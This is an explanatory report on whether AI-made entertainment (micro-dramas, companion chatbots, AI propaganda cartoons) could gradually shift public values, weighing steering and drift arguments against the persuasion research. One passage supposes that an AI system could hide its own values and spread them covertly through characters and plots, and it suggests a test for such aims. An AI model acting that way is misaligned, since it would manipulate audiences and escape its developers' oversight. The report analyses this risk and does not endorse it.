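# Can AI-Generated Entertainment Slowly Change Public Values?

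## What it would mean for entertainment to shift values

AI entertainment is anything people make with artificial intelligence, or an AI system produces directly, to entertain an audience, such as short videos, animated films, serial dramas, fiction and chatbot characters. It now has very large audiences. Whether years of using it could change what people value is an open question. Social scientists have asked the same question about novels, radio drama and television for decades.

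AI companies and research institutes already run persuasion evaluations, which measure how far an AI model can change people's beliefs or behaviour, or how often it tries to. Many of these tests consist of one conversation about one issue, so they might miss a change that built up over hundreds of hours of stories, none of which argued for anything. *AI as Entertainment* (Kommers and Holtzman, 2026) argues more broadly that the AI field is unprepared to measure how entertaining AI content affects society.

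### Beliefs, attitudes, norms and values

Suppose a woman spends her evenings for a year watching dramas in which the likeable couples have one child or none, while the big families are poor and always shouting. An interviewer asks for her views on family size before and after that year, and her answers differ. The change could have several different explanations.

She may have changed a factual belief. Perhaps she used to guess that women in her country have 2.5 children on average and now guesses 1.5, or she now thinks a third child costs more to raise than she used to think. Beliefs like these are right or wrong, and statistics could correct the wrong ones.

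An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as a policy or a group. She may have turned against a cash bonus for parents who have a third child, or come to think less of the couple down the road who have five children.

A perceived norm is what a person thinks others do or approve of. It can change while the person's own attitude stays the same. For example, a viewer may come to think that her neighbours would frown on a fourth pregnancy and still want four children herself.

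A value is a lasting view of what matters or how people should live, and it is broader than an opinion on one issue. If a woman once saw raising children as the most important part of life and now puts independence first, her values have changed. The change should show up in her answers to questions about marriage, work and the care of elderly parents, as well as about children.

A single survey question usually cannot separate values from other reasons for an answer. Someone who gives two as the ideal number of children may think that a couple can afford only two, that everybody has two, or that parents ought to have time for other things. To show a shift in values, a researcher needs to find that answers on several topics change together and that the changes last for months. Most studies of entertainment fall short of that standard because they measure beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, and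 do so soon after exposure.

A change in one category can lead to a change in another, though. A woman who wants four children may stop at two because she expects disapproval. If enough women do the same, small families become the norm, and children who grow up among them may come to prefer them. So a drama that changes a perceived norm could end up changing a value a generation later. A researcher who finds only a change in the perceived norm has found an early step in one way that values might change, and the later steps may never happen.

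### Three changes that look the same in a poll

Suppose two polls, ten years apart, show the share of adults who prefer small families rising from 50% to 54%. Some people may have changed their minds, but two other processes could produce the same numbers.

One way public values can shift is cohort replacement. A cohort is a group of people born in the same years, and over time older cohorts die while younger ones reach adulthood. If adult life lasts about sixty years, roughly a sixth of the adult population is replaced each decade. If 38% of the adults who die preferred small families and 62% of the new adults do, the national figure rises by a sixth of the 24-point difference, or 4 points, even though nobody has changed their mind.

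The other possibility is a change in what people say in public. Four in every hundred adults may have preferred small families all along, but told a survey interviewer so only once the opinion became respectable.

Researchers can partly separate these kinds of change. A panel study puts the same questions to the same people each time, so generational replacement cannot affect the result. Where no panel exists, researchers can compare people born in the same years across successive polls. Public talk is harder to separate from private opinion, but they can compare face-to-face answers with anonymous ones or look at behaviour, such as births when studying views on family size.

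Entertainment could still be the cause when a country's values change through cohort replacement. People may form their values mostly in youth and then keep them. If so, a medium popular with teenagers could change the country's values without changing any adult's mind. The effect would appear decades later, as those teenagers replaced older generations, and a trial on adults would find no effect. But younger cohorts also differ from older ones in schooling, housing costs, religion and much else, so a rising trend is very weak evidence that any particular medium caused it.

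### How big is a tenth of a standard deviation?

Studies measure values on different scales. In one, people rate their agreement from 1 to 7; in another, they give their ideal number of children. To compare results, researchers divide the change in the average answer by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much answers vary in a population. If the ideal number of children averages 2.5 with an SD of 1, a fall to 2.4 is a shift of 0.1 SD, which would happen if one person in ten wanted one fewer child.

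How much such a shift changes the share of people above a cutoff depends on where the cutoff is. Suppose that answers to a question about the importance of independence follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that the whole curve moves up by *d* SDs. The share of people above a cutoff *c* SDs above the old average is then 1 − Φ(*c* − *d*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. The value of *c* is 0 for a cutoff at the old median and might be 2 for one far out in the tail.

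| Shift in the average | Share above the old median | Share above a cut 2 SDs out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.3% |
| 0.05 SD | 52% | 2.6% |
| 0.1 SD | 54% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 SD | 58% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 SD | 69% | 6.7% |

Nobody would notice a shift of 0.1 SD in their friends. If you pick one person at random from before the shift and one from after, the second gives the higher answer about 53% of the time. An experiment needs roughly 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. But in a country of 100 million adults, the same shift moves 4 million people above the old median and about 600,000 above the cutoff for the extreme view, which increases the size of that group by about a quarter.

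The average also doesn't show who moved. If nine people in ten don't change and the tenth moves by a full SD, the average still rises by 0.1 SD. The share above the old median is then 53%, slightly less than if everyone had moved by 0.1 SD. But the share beyond the far cut reaches 3.6%, about what it would be if everyone had moved by 0.2 SD. A minority of very heavy users could produce a pattern like this, so it matters how exposure (how much of a given kind of content a person takes in, and over what period) varies between people.

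### What people watch, read and talk to

The largest audiences on record are in China, for micro-dramas, which are serials made for phone screens in very short episodes. Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026) puts the audience for AI short dramas at 600 million or more, without giving a source. People's Daily Online's *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026) gives an industry association's figure of more than 850 million users, but that figure covers all micro-dramas, including those made without AI. Supply is easier to count than viewers. The head of China's broadcasting regulator said in November that producers had released about 550,000 micro and short dramas in the first ten months of 2026, 17 times the total for all of 2025, and that more than 94% of them were AI-made.

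Viewing is concentrated in a few AI short dramas. According to Xinhua, only 1.3% reach 50 million views, the level at which an analytics firm estimates a title breaks even. One that did is *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, about a modern military unit that lands in medieval China, which has had more than 4 billion views since August. The series has 1,000 episodes, so if each view is one episode, the average episode has about 4 million views, and the loyal audience may be only a few million people. But a viewer who has followed it from the start has spent up to 33 hours with the same characters in under three months, and that is probably more relevant to whether the series shifts values than its total views.

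The 26-minute animated film *The Book of Strange Tales: Asking about the People* topped the rankings on Bilibili, a large Chinese video platform, and passed 14.5 million views by 25 August 2026. Jiang (2026), in *AI-generated Chinese short film goes viral*, describes a plot in which a historian sent to document monsters discovers that they are ordinary people suffering famine and forced labour, and must decide whether to record the truth or protect them with a lie. The visuals attracted viewers, who then argued about the historian's moral choice. An animated series from a university student's team in Suzhou has drawn over 1.5 billion views, according to Global Times' *Undergraduate generates 2 million yuan with AI-powered animated series* (2026).

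Much short video is lighter entertainment. Xinhua's *Viral AI-generated pets win hearts, revenue for Chinese creators* (2026) reports that clips under the hashtag "AI pets" have more than 3.1 billion views on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. A typical hit shows two cats trying to catch fish with a slice of bread. Outside China, the best figures are for how many videos are made. *Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up disclosures from the providers of video generators and estimates that they produce about 6.2 billion AI videos a year, more than half of them from a single product, Grok Imagine. Many of these may never be seen by anyone except the person who typed the prompt. A study by Kapwing, a company that sells video tools, comes closer to measuring what people see. Constantin's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (2026) reports that the study classed 59%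 of 10,742 TikTok videos shown to new accounts as AI-generated junk, three times the rate on YouTube Shorts. New accounts have no viewing history, so regular users may see much less of this junk, or more.

Fiction is the hardest to count. *To Prompt or Not to Prompt* (Jerrentrup and Villalba, 2026) describes people who generate stories to read themselves, and stories that only one person reads have no public view count.

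Role-play characters have the smallest audience here but possibly the deepest exposure. On Character.AI, users chat with an AI model playing a celebrity, a figure from a novel or a character that another user invented. Its chief executive stated in a sworn declaration to a bankruptcy court in October 2026 that the platform has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. Over a year, that would be about 730 hours. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, points out that the declaration elsewhere refers to "tens of millions of users", and that it is unclear whether the company measured usage before or after it barred under-18s from open-ended chats. The platform looks set to survive the bankruptcy. According to the company's notice of 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363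 Sales Auction* (2026), the winning bidder will keep it running but will not receive the accounts of users under 18. A court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December.

Those younger users matter most if people form their values early. The survey evidence on them is from 2025, before the ban. Kommers and Holtzman cite a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 73% had used an AI companion and just over half were regular users. The most common reason they gave, at 30%, was that it is entertaining. In a British survey of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17, a quarter said they used chatbots just for fun or escapism.

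### AI-assisted and mostly AI-made work

The term "AI entertainment" covers two different kinds of work. In AI-assisted work, a person decides on the plot, the characters and the point of the story, and uses AI to produce it. In mostly AI-made work, a model also writes the story, and people do little more than prompt it and approve the results.

The Bilibili film seems to belong with the assisted work, since the tools its creator listed all generate images or video, not scripts. The man behind the bread-fishing cats often generates a segment ten times or more before he is satisfied, and he added the second cat himself when the early clips failed. The student in Suzhou complained that AI scripts are often too flat. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) describes a studio that is leaving more of the work to AI, with staff building systems to script,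 storyboard, generate and revise short dramas. Role-play chat leaves even more to AI, since the user writes a brief description of a character and the model composes every line the character speaks.

The official statistics do not separate dramas scripted by people from those scripted by AI, so a drama counted in the 94% might be either. This gap matters because the two would affect values differently. When people write the stories, AI mainly makes them cheaper and more numerous, and the values in them come from several hundred thousand human projects. If a model writes them, any tendency it has, such as favoring a certain kind of ending, can recur across thousands of titles without anyone having chosen it.

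Platforms and governments also play a part. Fu Mingdong, an official at a research academy under the Chinese regulator, told a Beijing conference in November that deciding which content gets traffic is itself a form of guidance, People's Daily Online reported. The regulator also requires AI dramas to be labeled and platforms to vet them fully. By mid-September 2026, it had counted 68,000 rule-breaking micro-dramas taken down that year, according to *China's micro-drama users surpass 800 million as market tops 100 billion yuan* (Chen, 2026).

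## The case that AI entertainment could move values unnoticed

People who worry about AI entertainment make two arguments. One is about steering, in which a government, a company or an AI system with its own aims shapes the stories people choose for fun. The other is about drift, a change in public values that no person or system intended. The two arguments need different evidence because only steering requires a motive.

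### Deliberate steering

Quick attempts to change people's minds mostly fail. In her 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, AI safety researcher Beth Barnes notes that political canvassing in the United States seems to have very small effects, and that only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. She finds this unsurprising, since evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in a short encounter with someone they have no reason to trust. But she thinks friends and partners probably have much more influence because they have much more time. No campaign can afford to send a charming person to spend hundreds of hours with each voter, but anyone who enjoys an AI character's company could spend that long with it.

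Barnes describes a "companion bot" designed for one individual, who can talk to it as much as they like. She calls the bot moderately persuasive if there is an even chance that, after some months, the person has an emotional bond with it and it affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. Her definition also requires that whoever runs the bot can control which opinions it conveys. Barnes gave a 30% chance that such a bot would be feasible at least a year before AI could do long-term strategic planning, but called her numbers "very made-up".

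If Character.AI's users really do spend two hours a day with its characters, that is enough time for the characters to influence them as a partner would. An experiment could test whether this happens. Researchers would randomly assign people either a character with a certain outlook or an equally charming one without it. If the characters do have this influence, the first group should move towards that outlook over several months compared with the second, and the gap should widen with the hours they spend.

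Barnes expected the entertainment industry to pay to develop realistic, attractive characters that a company can steer, because they would make money even if nobody used them for propaganda. In two of her scenarios for ten years ahead, people talk for fun with AI characters that are as funny and charismatic as some of the best humans. A government or advertiser could then buy influence over a character that already had an audience.

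That audience may also be less wary. Viewers expect a party broadcast to try to persuade them and can argue back, but they may not do so with a cartoon. *Od Disneyja do Maše* (2026), a summary of a Guardian feature by the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna, reports that the philosopher Michał Klincewicz told the newspaper that animation delivers a message in a form that feels familiar and less threatening. Klincewicz helped to coin the word "slopaganda" for AI-made propaganda (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025, *Slopaganda*). Researchers could test his point by putting the same message in a story and in an advertisement. If the idea is right, fewer people should notice an attempt to persuade them in the story, and the views of those who miss it should change more.

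Repeated exposure could make up for influence that fades. As Barnes points out, a persuader doesn't have to convince anyone permanently, so long as people come back before the effect wears off. Suppose that each daily episode of a drama moves a viewer by 0.005 SD, and that 5% of the accumulated shift fades every day. The shift levels off when the daily gain equals the daily loss, at 0.005 ÷ 0.05 = 0.1 SD, and reaches most of that level in two months. An experiment that showed people a single episode could easily miss the effect, because it would need about 628,000 people in each group to detect it. But on the same assumptions, half the shift disappears within two weeks of the last episode. The change in values would last only if people kept watching, or if something else, such as friends who watched the same dramas, kept it in place.

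Cheap production matters because filling a country's screens with a certain outlook used to take thousands of willing writers, actors and animators. Barnes suggests that the creative professions in the United States are more left-leaning, cosmopolitan and atheistic than the typical American, so populists have lacked people to make their case, and AI could partly remove that shortage. Foreign governments have also struggled with sounding foreign. Emma Briant, a propaganda expert, told the BBC in an interview republished by MyJoyOnline that AI tools trained mostly on Western data help authoritarian states make content that suits Western culture. The fall in cost is the best-supported part of the steering argument, given the hundreds of thousands of AI dramas that Chinese producers released this year. But viewers have limited time. If a shortage of willing writers was what held propagandists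 back, audiences should now be spending more of their time on sponsored stories, not just have more of them to choose from.

AI can also fit a story to its viewer. Daniel Kokotajlo, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, lists several technologies that could improve together. "Analyzers" extend the focus groups and split tests of political campaigns to many more kinds of content. "Feeders" are the recommendation algorithms that decide what each person sees. These systems can learn constantly from the whole population, while past propagandists learned slowly from noisy signals. Language models also make it easy to estimate a user's ideology, so a company could train a system to change it. Kokotajlo argues that even modest gains matter, and gives the example of a message that spreads 10% better than its rival. If that advantage held at every round of sharing, the message would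 reach 2.6 times as many new people in the tenth round. Tailoring matters here only if a story written for one viewer shifts that person more than it shifts a stranger, which an experiment could test.

The last premise is that viewers would have no single message to object to. Suppose a government wants people to have more children. If it paid for dramas full of speeches about motherhood, viewers would laugh at them. But it could quietly ask platforms to recommend a few more of the existing dramas in which large families are happy. Every title would be an ordinary comedy or romance, so nobody could call any one of them propaganda. In Barnes's middle scenario, states similarly keep chatbots off most controversial subjects, use them to push gently on less central ones, and filter what else people see. In her optimistic scenario, by contrast, a state creates an AI celebrity who praises the ruling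 party, and the public ridicules it.

People have missed this sort of influence before. The CIA secretly paid for the 1954 British cartoon of *Animal Farm*, which replaced George Orwell's ending with one in which the animals overthrow the pigs. Federalna recounts that the funding became known only decades later. To find a campaign spread over thousands of titles, investigators would need the platform's instructions, or a record of what it recommended before and after the campaign began.

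An AI system could also steer public values itself. A model with unusual values that is not powerful enough to take over the world could hide those values and hope for total control later. If it already writes for hundreds of millions of people, it could instead start spreading its values now, by giving them to characters whom audiences admire or by writing plots in which they are normal. People have changed their minds before about moustaches, opera and how many children to have, so an AI system might change their minds again. A system that cares only about how much of the future reflects its values might value a guaranteed 1% of the influence over the future as highly as a 1% chance of all of it. Such influence might be harmless if the values were mild and people liked the stories.

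This version assumes more than the others, because the model must have stable aims and express them across many separate stories, and audiences must adopt them. Researchers could look for such aims by asking a model for thousands of stories under widely varied instructions and checking whether the stories favour something that neither its developer nor its users asked for. A positive result wouldn't prove that the model has an aim, because a habit left over from training could produce the same pattern.

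Neither Barnes nor Kokotajlo thinks extreme outcomes are likely. Barnes guessed that persuasion was perhaps a tenth as serious a threat as the standard scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defences against them to improve too, leaving people somewhat worse at working out what is true. That is compatible with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which could still matter across a country.

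### Political entertainment in 2026

The most widely viewed foreign influence campaign of the year came from Explosive Media, an outlet in Tehran. It started in June 2025 with one-minute Farsi videos presented by human hosts, which few people watched. On 7 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, it switched to AI animations in English that look like Lego films. *Slopaganda Comes of Age* (Al Yafai, 2026) describes one in which a toy Donald Trump plays dice in a casino and sinks into a pile of Epstein files while a rapper taunts him.

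RRM Canada's *Explosive Media*, a report from a Canadian government unit that tracks foreign information operations, estimates that at least 83 million users, and probably 200 million, saw the videos in March. The unit describes the 83 million as viewers in one place and views in another, so the number of people could be lower. The unit links the outlet to Saeed Jalili, who represents Iran's Supreme Leader on the country's national security council. The outlet's representative told the BBC that the team has fewer than ten people. After first denying any connection to the Iranian government, the representative said it is a "customer".

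A very small team can now reach a huge foreign audience. Analysts at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, credit the humour with attracting people who had little interest in politics and would otherwise have ignored content about the war. That fits the idea that entertainment lowers people's guard. But view counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Some anecdotes suggest the videos spread false beliefs. For example, a TikTok influencer in the United States repeated their false story that the rescue of an American pilot was really a mission to seize uranium. But the videos mainly target attitudes to a war and a president, not beliefs about single events. They also last only a few minutes each, so they are a poor test of what hundreds of hours might do to values. It is also unclear how much the animation helped, because Explosive Media changed its language and format at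 the same time, just as the war made the subject urgent.

China's state broadcaster, CCTV, depicted the same war in a five-minute AI animation modelled on classic martial arts films. Newsday reported that in the film, a white eagle in royal dress sends an army against a group of Persian cats, who lose their leader, vow to fight on and close a crucial trade route. Alicja Bachulska, an analyst at the European Council on Foreign Relations, told DW that AI makes official narratives "much more palatable" than dry television coverage does. Meredith Chen reports in *White eagles and Persian cats* that the film also set off a wave of sequels by ordinary users. Fans who make sequels spread the state's version of the war for free, but they may just like the genre.

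The politics of these videos are obvious, and obvious messages can backfire. In April, Trump posted an AI image of himself as a Christ-like healer. Some of his supporters called it blasphemous, and the post came down. If quiet steering is happening, examples will be much harder to find. That is a reason to look carefully, but a lack of examples isn't evidence that it is happening.

The dispute over *Masha and the Bear*, a Russian children's series made without AI, shows how hard it is to establish even that a cartoon carries a message. In July 2026, more than 50 British parliamentarians asked the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, to have it taken off streaming services. They cited an episode in which Masha guards the Bear's vegetable garden in a cap like those of the NKVD, Stalin's secret police, and then in a tank crew's helmet, according to Meduza's *British lawmakers demand ban on Russian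 cartoon ‘Masha and the Bear’* (2026). The studio denies that the show is propaganda and says it gets no money from the Russian state. Ukraine imposed sanctions on the studio in August.

The audience is large enough to matter. Hallam (2026), in *'Masha and the Bear'*, reports that the cartoon has more than 54 billion views on YouTube, and that its Ukrainian-language channel had 800 million in 2025, during the war. But The Spectator Australia's *In defence of Masha and the Bear* (2026) ridicules the idea that a cartoon character's clothes could brainwash British toddlers. The Moscow Times' *How 'Masha and the Bear' Upset This Putinist Activist* (2025) describes the opposite complaint, from a Russian political activist who wants Russia to restrict the show because it contradicts traditional Russian values. Earlier Russian critics disliked the girl's mischief and the Bear's gentle parenting.

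Both sides argue from the show's content. Finding out whether it changes children would mean comparing those who watch it a lot with similar children who don't, and asking how they feel about Russia, soldiers or obedience. The Bear himself may be a bigger concern than the caps. A Ukrainian government centre against disinformation also objects to him as a large, good-natured image of Russia, Shepparton News reported. Years of affection for a character are a more plausible influence on a small child than a hat few viewers would recognise. That influence is also much harder to object to, since a regulator can cut a scene with a cap in it but can hardly ban a character for being kind.

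### Unplanned drift

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed version of the drift argument. It argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Its chapter on culture starts from the theory of cultural evolution, in which ideas, customs and values compete to spread from person to person, a little as genes do. Some, such as a recipe or a way of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses.

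Until now, both kinds have needed human hosts. A custom that made its followers healthier or richer tended to spread with them, and one that ruined a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. A village whose stories persuaded everyone to have no children would eventually die out, and its stories would die with it. Kulveit and colleagues call this a guardrail, but admit that it is far from perfect, since many harmful ideologies have lasted a long time.

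AI could remove the guardrail because it can take over every human role in culture. Printing presses, cameras and web analytics changed how culture spread, but people still had to create it and pass it on. An AI system can write a story, choose who sees it and, in time, be part of the audience. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to welcome the change because AI systems offer endless patience and affection, and their work is cheap and personal. They also expect that once most entertainment runs through these systems, anyone who refuses to use them will be left out of the conversation. Society will need time to develop "cultural antibodies", the kind of wariness that people slowly learned towards spam and social media addiction.

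The next step is a change in which shows succeed. Suppose that a platform's dramas differ only in the families they show. In a tenth of them, small families are happy and big ones miserable. People watch these dramas for slightly longer, perhaps because they have more quarrels, so the system that selects what to make raises their output by 5% a month relative to the rest. They make up 26% of the total after two years and 54% after four, although nobody at the company has an opinion about family size. A human writer or editor might have turned some of these plots down as unkind or untrue, even if they were popular. A system that maximises viewing time would not reject them for those reasons unless somebody designed it to.

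AI also speeds up the process. If the system adjusted its output every week instead of every month, the same change would take 48 weeks. Kulveit and colleagues argue that speed is dangerous even when the goal is only to please people, because it helps systems find human weaknesses and leaves society less time to learn to resist. Fast selection might also spread more extreme ideologies and displace customs that developed over centuries to balance competing interests.

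Selection could also start to favour stories that AI models reproduce easily. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text went into the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1, now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a cultural pattern can persist partly because AI models reproduce it easily, but not that Sydney changed anyone's values. A plot or ending that AI models often produce could persist in the same way, and some evidence suggests that their stories resemble one another more than human stories do.

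Facebook has a cruder example of values spreading without anyone planning it. Wilkins (2026), in *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops*, describes content farms that post videos of AI-generated American soldiers. One soldier asks viewers to remember that he was someone's son, and to follow the account if they still support veterans. That account started posting in July and has more than 113,000 followers. The videos are full of patriotism and sacrifice, but Wilkins thinks their makers are after likes and follows. They would presumably switch to another subject if it brought in more of both.

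Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, human culture thrives but loses importance, as has happened to many Indigenous cultures in North America. Indigenous artists there have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but little influence in the countries around them. AI systems would produce most entertainment, still for human audiences, while human creators worked in niches or gave high-level direction. Kulveit and colleagues don't consider this obviously bad in itself, but people would find it harder to correct a harmful trend. In the extreme outcome, AI systems mostly exchange culture with each other, and people can no longer follow it. The slow drift in values that this report examines could happen long before that.

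Most steps in the argument are empirical, though the last is partly a moral judgement.

| Step | What would have to be observed |
|---|---|
| Dependence on people used to limit harmful culture | In the historical record, communities that adopted harmful customs shrank, or gave the customs up, more often than chance would predict |
| AI takes over making, choosing and spreading stories | People spend a growing share of their viewing hours on stories that no person wrote or selected |
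| Selection changes the values in stories | The values in popular stories move away from those in earlier human work, towards whatever holds attention or comes easily to models |
| Audiences follow | Heavy viewers' values later move the same way, and further than those of similar light viewers |
| The change is bad for people | Health, relationships or the ability to change course get worse; beyond that, people have to decide which values are better |

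Cultural change is hard to judge morally because culture shapes the standards people judge it by. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the modern Western idea of individual freedom as a source of meaning would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. If a century of AI dramas made people care less about independence and more about harmony, they might well be glad of the change.

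The assumption that audiences would change with the stories has the least support in the chapter. Kulveit and colleagues explain why the stories might change, but they mostly assume this effect on people. A platform's stories could mostly show large families as miserable for four years, and its viewers could still want three children.

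## The case that the effect will be small, or no different from ordinary culture

People who doubt that AI entertainment is a threat tend to argue both that it will hardly change anyone's values and that stories have always changed values, often for the better, so a change would be no cause for alarm. These arguments are in tension, because anyone who credits novels with turning readers against slavery accepts that fiction can shift values, and so can't just assume that a year of AI dramas won't. The first argument is a prediction that data could refute, but the second is mainly a moral judgement and could still hold even if values were found to have changed a lot.

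### Why the effect might be small

Political campaigns are among the most expensive attempts at mass persuasion, and they seem to achieve very little. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews the evidence. Candidates, parties and interest groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections. But when the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on advertising and campaign contact in general elections, they found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Their nine new experiments also averaged zero. Another team removed political adverts from Facebook and Instagram users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout. Commercial advertising does a little better. Across 751 estimates, a 1% rise in advertising raised sales by 0.12% on average,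 so a company that doubled its advertising would sell about 9% more.

One experiment bears directly on whether small effects build up. Aggarwal and colleagues showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, or about three a day, and changed turnout only slightly. If each advert had moved a voter by 0.005 SD, with 5% of the accumulated shift fading daily, the total would have levelled off at about 0.3 SD, and turnout would probably have changed more than slightly. So either each advert had a much smaller effect or the effect faded much faster.

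People worried about AI entertainment might reply that adverts are short. If each lasted 30 seconds, 754 adverts would take a little over six hours to watch. By Character.AI's figures, its average user spends that long with its characters in about three days. The voters also knew that someone was trying to win their vote. These studies measured votes, turnout, sales and opinions of candidates, and values might respond differently, though a value someone has held since childhood is probably harder to change than an opinion of a senator.

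In the laboratory, AI models look much more persuasive than adverts. Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, describes a British experiment in which more than 42,000 people discussed politics with AI models and moved by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, but the researchers paid them to take part. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that the hard part is getting people's attention at all. People may also be harder to persuade when they are using AI for their own purposes, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found in an eight-week experiment with a covertly opinionated chatbot.

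*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. The effect on a population is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by the average change among them. If one person in a hundred has a conversation that moves them 10 points, the national average moves by 0.1 points. Simon reports the team's estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuades a voter for $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful for a campaign, but it isn't a radical change.

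Entertainment largely avoids the problem of reception, though, because people choose to watch dramas they enjoy. Simon and Altay themselves list entertainment among the things that compete with political messages for attention. The attention argument does rule out a large effect from most individual titles, since very few AI short dramas find a large audience, and it is a good reason to ignore figures for how many dramas studios make. It is much weaker for the few dramas that people follow for months.

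The sceptics have a better case on acceptance. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that the most persuasive AI models were those that made the most checkable claims in a conversation. A romance contains very few such claims. Personalising the message increased persuasion by less than one percentage point, though Kokotajlo's argument about persuasion tools relies partly on personalisation. People who worry about AI entertainment can reply that stories persuade differently, because viewers grow fond of characters who live in a certain way and don't fact-check fiction. That is plausible, but if it is true, persuasive chatbots are not strong evidence that AI stories will be persuasive.

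People also choose what they watch. Simon and Altay point out that much of the audience for misinformation goes looking for it. People who already dislike vaccines, for example, are much more likely to visit vaccine-sceptical websites. Similarly, a viewer who wants a big family might give up on dramas in which big families are miserable, and those dramas would then mostly reach people who already thought badly of big families.

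But people often pick entertainment for reasons unrelated to its values. A fan of *Armed into the Song Dynasty* may watch for the time travel and still be exposed to whatever the series implies about soldiers and emperors. People can also choose only from what is available. Monash Lens' *Entertainment v culture* describes a hypothetical streaming service that generates a film for each viewer, who picks the genre, the stars and some plot devices from a list. A viewer could request a romantic comedy, but the film's idea of a good marriage would come from the model. Researchers could test how well choice protects viewers by measuring their values before a series starts and checking whether those values predict who stops watching. If the values don't predict this, viewers aren't filtering out the values they dislike.

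The effect may also be small because rival messages cancel out. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, raises this possibility for AI content written for both sides of an argument. Whether it would happen with stories depends on how similar their leans are. Suppose each story leans one way or the other by a typical amount of 1 unit, and someone watches *n* of them. If the leans of any two stories have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical size of the average lean is √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*). With 100 unrelated stories, *ρ* is 0 and the result is 0.1 units. If *ρ* is only 0.2, perhaps because the same model wrote them all, the result is 0.46, and no number of further stories would bring it below about 0.45.

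Elections also have an opposing party that answers back, but on many of the values in a family drama, such as how much a grown son owes his mother, nobody campaigns for the other side.

Audiences can also resist persuasion. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, argues that people find reasons to discount information they disagree with, as they already do with politicians and news media they distrust. In one experiment that Simon and Altay cite, repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less. A drama that lectures might similarly alienate the viewers it was meant to persuade.

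A slant too subtle for viewers to notice may also be too subtle to change their views. People who worry about AI-generated entertainment expect a subtle slant to avoid resistance, because viewers would see no message to object to. That works only if a theme can appear often enough to affect people but too rarely for them to notice it. An experiment could test this by varying how many episodes carry the theme, then recording who noticed it and whose views changed.

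Simon and Altay also suspect that the fear has psychological causes. People tend to think that media affect others more than themselves, and new technologies have repeatedly set off panics. This is a good reason to distrust the intuition that AI dramas must be powerful, but it is weak evidence about their actual influence, since people would overestimate other viewers' gullibility whether or not the dramas were powerful.

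The research on campaigns makes large, rapid changes in values look unlikely. It doesn't rule out a shift of 0.1 SD over several years, and Simon and Altay accept that media have small, indirect effects, for instance on which issues people think about. They also note that party loyalty often forms early in life. The experiments studied adult voters, whose attitudes tend to be fairly stable, so the results are weak evidence about teenagers.

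### "Thick entertainment"

Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) to turn readers against slavery, and hardly anyone now wishes she had failed. If AI stories made people kinder to their stepchildren, a survey would record a change in values, and most people would welcome it. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford similarly argues that it is good news that people listen to chatbots, because chatbots persuade mainly with evidence and argument. That reasoning is harder to apply to fiction, which offers little evidence, so judging whether a story has done people good requires another standard.

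Kommers and Holtzman argue that tests of AI cover both the benefits and the harms of intelligence, but almost only the harms of culture. A developer may check whether a model's stories are prejudiced, but rarely whether anyone is better off for having read them. Tests of moral reasoning have the same gap, since they measure departures from a consensus and would not identify a moral genius. They expect that companies without a better measure will fall back on engagement, as social media platforms did, because it is easy to count.

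Their alternative is "thick entertainment". The name comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who argued that nobody can explain what a symbol means without describing the society that uses it. For example, a swastika stands for Nazism in Europe and for well-being in Hinduism and Buddhism. A count of views likewise can't show what a story meant to the people who watched it. Kommers and Holtzman don't commit to a definition of thickness, but they suggest several things to measure:

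- **Friction** is the resistance that makes an experience memorable, as when a novel shows something familiar in a new light. Chatbots trained to agree with their users have very little of it.
- **Ambiguity** is the room a story leaves for interpretation. AI developers usually try to minimise it, whereas a good story needs some.
- **Judgement over time** is the difference between what people enjoy in the moment and what they value in retrospect. Someone may race through forty episodes in a night and wish the next morning that they had slept.

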